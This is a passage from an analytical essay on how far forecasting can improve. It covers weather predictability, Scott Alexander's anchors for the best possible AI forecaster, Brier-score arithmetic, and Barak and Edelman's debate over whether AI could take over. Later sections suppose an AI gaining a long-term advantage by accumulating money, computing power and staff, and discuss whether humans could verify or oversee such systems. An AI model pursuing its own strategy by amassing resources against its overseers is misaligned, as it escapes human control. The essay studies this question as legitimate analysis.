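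A forecast useful for 9.3 days is still well within the two-week limit, but Vonich and Hakim challenge that limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions until the AI model GraphCast reproduced that weather as closely as possible. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 percent, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They infer that large weather systems may be predictable for at least that long.

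Adjusted starting conditions can compensate for GraphCast's own faults as well as for errors in measurement. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. They accept that nobody yet knows how to find such conditions without knowing the outcome. Their result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is the exact limit, but it doesn't enable forecasters to predict further ahead.

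The limit also applies only to some kinds of forecast. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) explains that sea temperature, soil moisture and snow cover change slowly, so they carry information about the weather weeks or months ahead. A forecaster may therefore be able to say that next month will be wetter than usual, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon. In December 2026, *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) announced ECMWF's first AI model for this range, which makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

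Politics and business have no comparable theory. Nobody has equations for how a government behaves or knows how fast errors in predicting it double. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and they think this probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in principle. They leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Even if it is, elections add up the choices of millions of people, and the total can be predictable when individual choices are not.

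### Alexander's three guesses

Scott Alexander had no theory of the limit of forecasting, so in August 2026 he tried to guess it by analogy on Astral Codex Ten. He used a scale on which the average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30, professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of outstanding forecasters with good tools, scores 40 to 50. He then made three assumptions, which he calls anchors, about the best possible AI.

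| Assumption | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| AI will beat the best people by as much as betting markets beat simple models | 56 |
| AI will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats professional forecasters | 65 |
| The best forecasters are as far from perfect forecasting as the best chess players are from perfect chess | 85 |

The first anchor is the size of one past improvement, in sport and films, and using it requires assuming that the next improvement will be as large. Both methods compared already existed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far either was from the best attainable accuracy.

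The second anchor depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. Alexander uses 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adds another 15 to get 65. The 50 comes from the team's own track-record page, which he describes as "something of an advertisement". A reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic. That is only 5 points above the professionals, so the same method would give 45, which is lower than the first anchor.

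For the third, Alexander notes that chess programs can now give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. He rounds this up to three pawns, which he says is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. The equivalent gap he uses in forecasting is the 15 points between Samotsvety and the professionals. Tripling it gives 45, and adding that to the professionals' 35 gives 80, while adding it to Samotsvety's 50 gives 95. His figure of 85 lies between the two. If Samotsvety's score were 40, the gap would be only 5 points and the same calculation would give 50 to 55.

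Chess is also a poor guide to irreducible error. Everything that determines the best move is on the board, so the gap between people and perfect play is entirely human error. A forecaster's remaining error comes partly from human error and partly from missing information, and chess can't be used to estimate how much comes from each.

Alexander acknowledges most of this, saying that some reference scores are guesses, that AI did more and more of his arithmetic, and that equal steps on the scale don't represent equal progress. The anchors are best read as examples of how much forecasting might improve if it improves about as much as other things have. They don't rule out a ceiling on accuracy just above the professionals' level.

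### What an average of 54 percent means

Alexander also translates the scores into probabilities. If a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that later happens, the best possible forecaster would, on average, give it 54 percent under the first anchor, 56 under the second and 62 under the third. He admits this may sound disappointing.

It sounds smaller than it is. The calculation that follows is not Alexander's. It assumes that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and that half of the events priced at 50 percent happen. Let p be the forecaster's probability for such an event, and v the variance of p from one event to another. Calibration means that events with forecast p happen a share p of the time, so p averages 0.5, and the average of p² is 0.25 + v. High forecasts are more common among the events that happen, which gives

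average p for events that happen = (average of p²) / 0.5 = 0.5 + 2v

expected Brier score = average of p(1 − p) = 0.25 − v

| Average forecast for events that happen | Variance of forecasts | Typical distance from 50 percent | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the market) | 0 | 0 points | 0.25 |
| 54% | 0.02 | 14 points | 0.23 |
| 56% | 0.03 | 17 points | 0.22 |
| 62% | 0.06 | 24 points | 0.19 |

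A forecaster who says 64 percent for half of these events and 36 percent for the rest fits the 54 percent row. Of the events that happen, 64 percent had the higher forecast and 36 percent had the lower one, so their average forecast is about 54 percent. That is only 4 points above 50 because the average includes the 36 percent forecasts, which moved in the wrong direction.

Even at the most modest anchor, the forecaster typically disagrees with the market by 14 points and is right to do so. The improvement looks much smaller when measured by the Brier score, which falls by only 8 percent. These figures apply only where the market is at 50 percent, which leaves the most room for improvement.

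### When a better forecast changes a decision

A more accurate forecast has practical value only if somebody acts differently because of it. Suppose a company faces a 50 percent risk of losing $100,000 and can pay for a precaution that removes the risk. It should pay whenever the precaution costs less than $100,000 times the probability of the loss. The table shows the company's average cost, including the precaution and any losses, with different forecasts.

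| Cost of the precaution | Always 50 percent | 36 or 64 percent | 25 or 75 percent | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $10 |
| $40 | $40 | $38 | $32.50 | $20 |
| $50 | $50 | $43 | $37.50 | $25 |

Small gains in accuracy are worth most when the decision is close. When the precaution costs $20, the company should buy it at any of the forecast probabilities, so the better forecasts save nothing. When it costs $50, buying and not buying are equally good at a forecast of 50 percent, and the forecaster who says 36 or 64 percent instead saves the company 14 percent.

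A small average gain becomes reliable over many decisions. A trader who can bet $1 at even odds on whichever side the 36-or-64 forecaster favours makes an average of 28 cents per bet, before fees. A single bet still loses 36 percent of the time, but after 100 independent bets of the same size, the chance of being behind is well under 1 percent. Insurers, lenders and hospitals make thousands of similar decisions, so they can count on getting the average benefit.

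In a bet, one side's gain is the other side's loss, so a small lead in accuracy can bring a large reward. A trader can be far from the ceiling and still profit by being more accurate than the people on the other side of the market. The reward shrinks as others catch up. If every trader had the 36-or-64 forecasts, prices would move to 36 and 64, and nobody could profit from the forecasts.

Slow institutions waste much of the value of better forecasts. A ministry that sets its budget once a year gains little from a forecast that improves every week. Alexander suspects that the benefits of better AI forecasters are insignificant compared with what governments could gain by listening to existing markets and forecasters at all. The bail estimates partly support him, since a city could have achieved the simulated reductions in crime or jailing with a fairly ordinary algorithm.

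Alexander also expects a much better forecaster to be better at designing policies and at noticing dangers nobody has asked about, such as a new pandemic. If so, forecasting scores understate the forecaster's value. This is plausible, but designing a good policy takes different skills from estimating a probability, and the scores don't measure those skills.

### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

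The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence will help least with the longest plans. At first, predicting further ahead takes more skill, and the most sophisticated methods have a large lead. Eventually the future becomes so uncertain that nobody can beat a simple rule of thumb. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage at medium range, in work such as engineering, where people can test a result soon after it is finished. They expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage over a human one, if any.

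A calculation with Alexander's figures partly supports them. Suppose a secret plan has ten stages, and at each stage two options look equally good but only one works. A planner who guesses will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. One who picks correctly 64 percent of the time will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and one who does so 75 percent of the time about once in 18. The better planners are far more likely to succeed than the guesser, but all three will probably fail.

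Most real strategies allow corrections. If the planners can go back after a mistake and take the other option, all three will finish. The guesser will need 15 attempts on average to complete the ten stages, and the other two will need 13.6 and 12.5. Better foresight then saves some time, which matters a lot only in a race.

Chaos is also a poor description of some long-run changes. Temperature varies around a norm, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries. A planner who can't tell which products will sell in ten years can still be confident that money, computing power and skilled staff will be useful. Barak and Edelman could reply that seeing this takes no great intelligence, but acquiring those things faster than a rival largely involves medium-range tasks, such as engineering and marketing, at which they expect AI to excel. An AI could therefore gain a long-term advantage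 without being especially good at long-term prediction.

Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees 0.85. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent. This is weak evidence, because in the same data chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Boards also choose leaders for experience and social skill, so the average score doesn't show how much a more intelligent leader with the same experience would add. The dispute is also about intelligence far beyond the human range, which none of the men tested had.

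### How much of the advantage people could take for themselves

Barak and Edelman's more durable argument is that an AI pursuing its own long-term strategy would compete with people who have AI engineers and advisers, so it should not be compared with a lone, unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise compare AI with trained teams that have tools. By this standard, much of the error in expert judgment gives a machine no lasting advantage, because people can remove it themselves.

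In hiring, an employer can gain the formula's whole advantage over the interviewer by using the formula. In forecasting, people have already made most of the improvement that anyone has measured. If superforecasters could have improved only from 0.08 to 0.064, selection, training and teamwork had already covered 87 percent of the distance from the untrained individuals' score to that limit. Weather forecasters have gone furthest. Leading centres are putting AI models into daily use, and nobody asks whether the models can beat an unaided meteorologist.

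However, in the trial of GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases, doctors who could consult the model achieved only about a ninth of the gain it offered. To achieve all of it, they would have had to let the model decide.

People may also end up with nothing to add. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since much stronger programs arrived, presumably because the human partners were no longer needed. A person with a chess program still plays as well as the program if they never overrule it. Where decisions take milliseconds, as in some kinds of trading, the delay from even asking for a person's approval would outweigh the benefit.

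Handing the decision to a tool is safe only if the tool's goals match those of its users. Barak and Edelman hope to rely on AI systems with short-term goals, whose work people can check. They note that checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though physicists took generations to discover it. But many goals, even short-term ones, are hard to state precisely. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but no test fully covers a goal like "keep our network secure."

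Nobody can check a forecast in advance either. Only a track record can show whether to trust a forecaster, and building one takes time. For the forecaster who says 36 or 64 percent when the market says 50, the expected lead in Brier score is about 0.02 per question, while luck moves the difference on a single question by about 0.13. The lead would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 190 independent questions. For a forecaster who says 25 or 75, about 50 would be enough. A lender could collect that many outcomes in weeks, but a government choosing a strategy for the next twenty years could not, so it might have access to a much better forecaster and no good way of knowing it.
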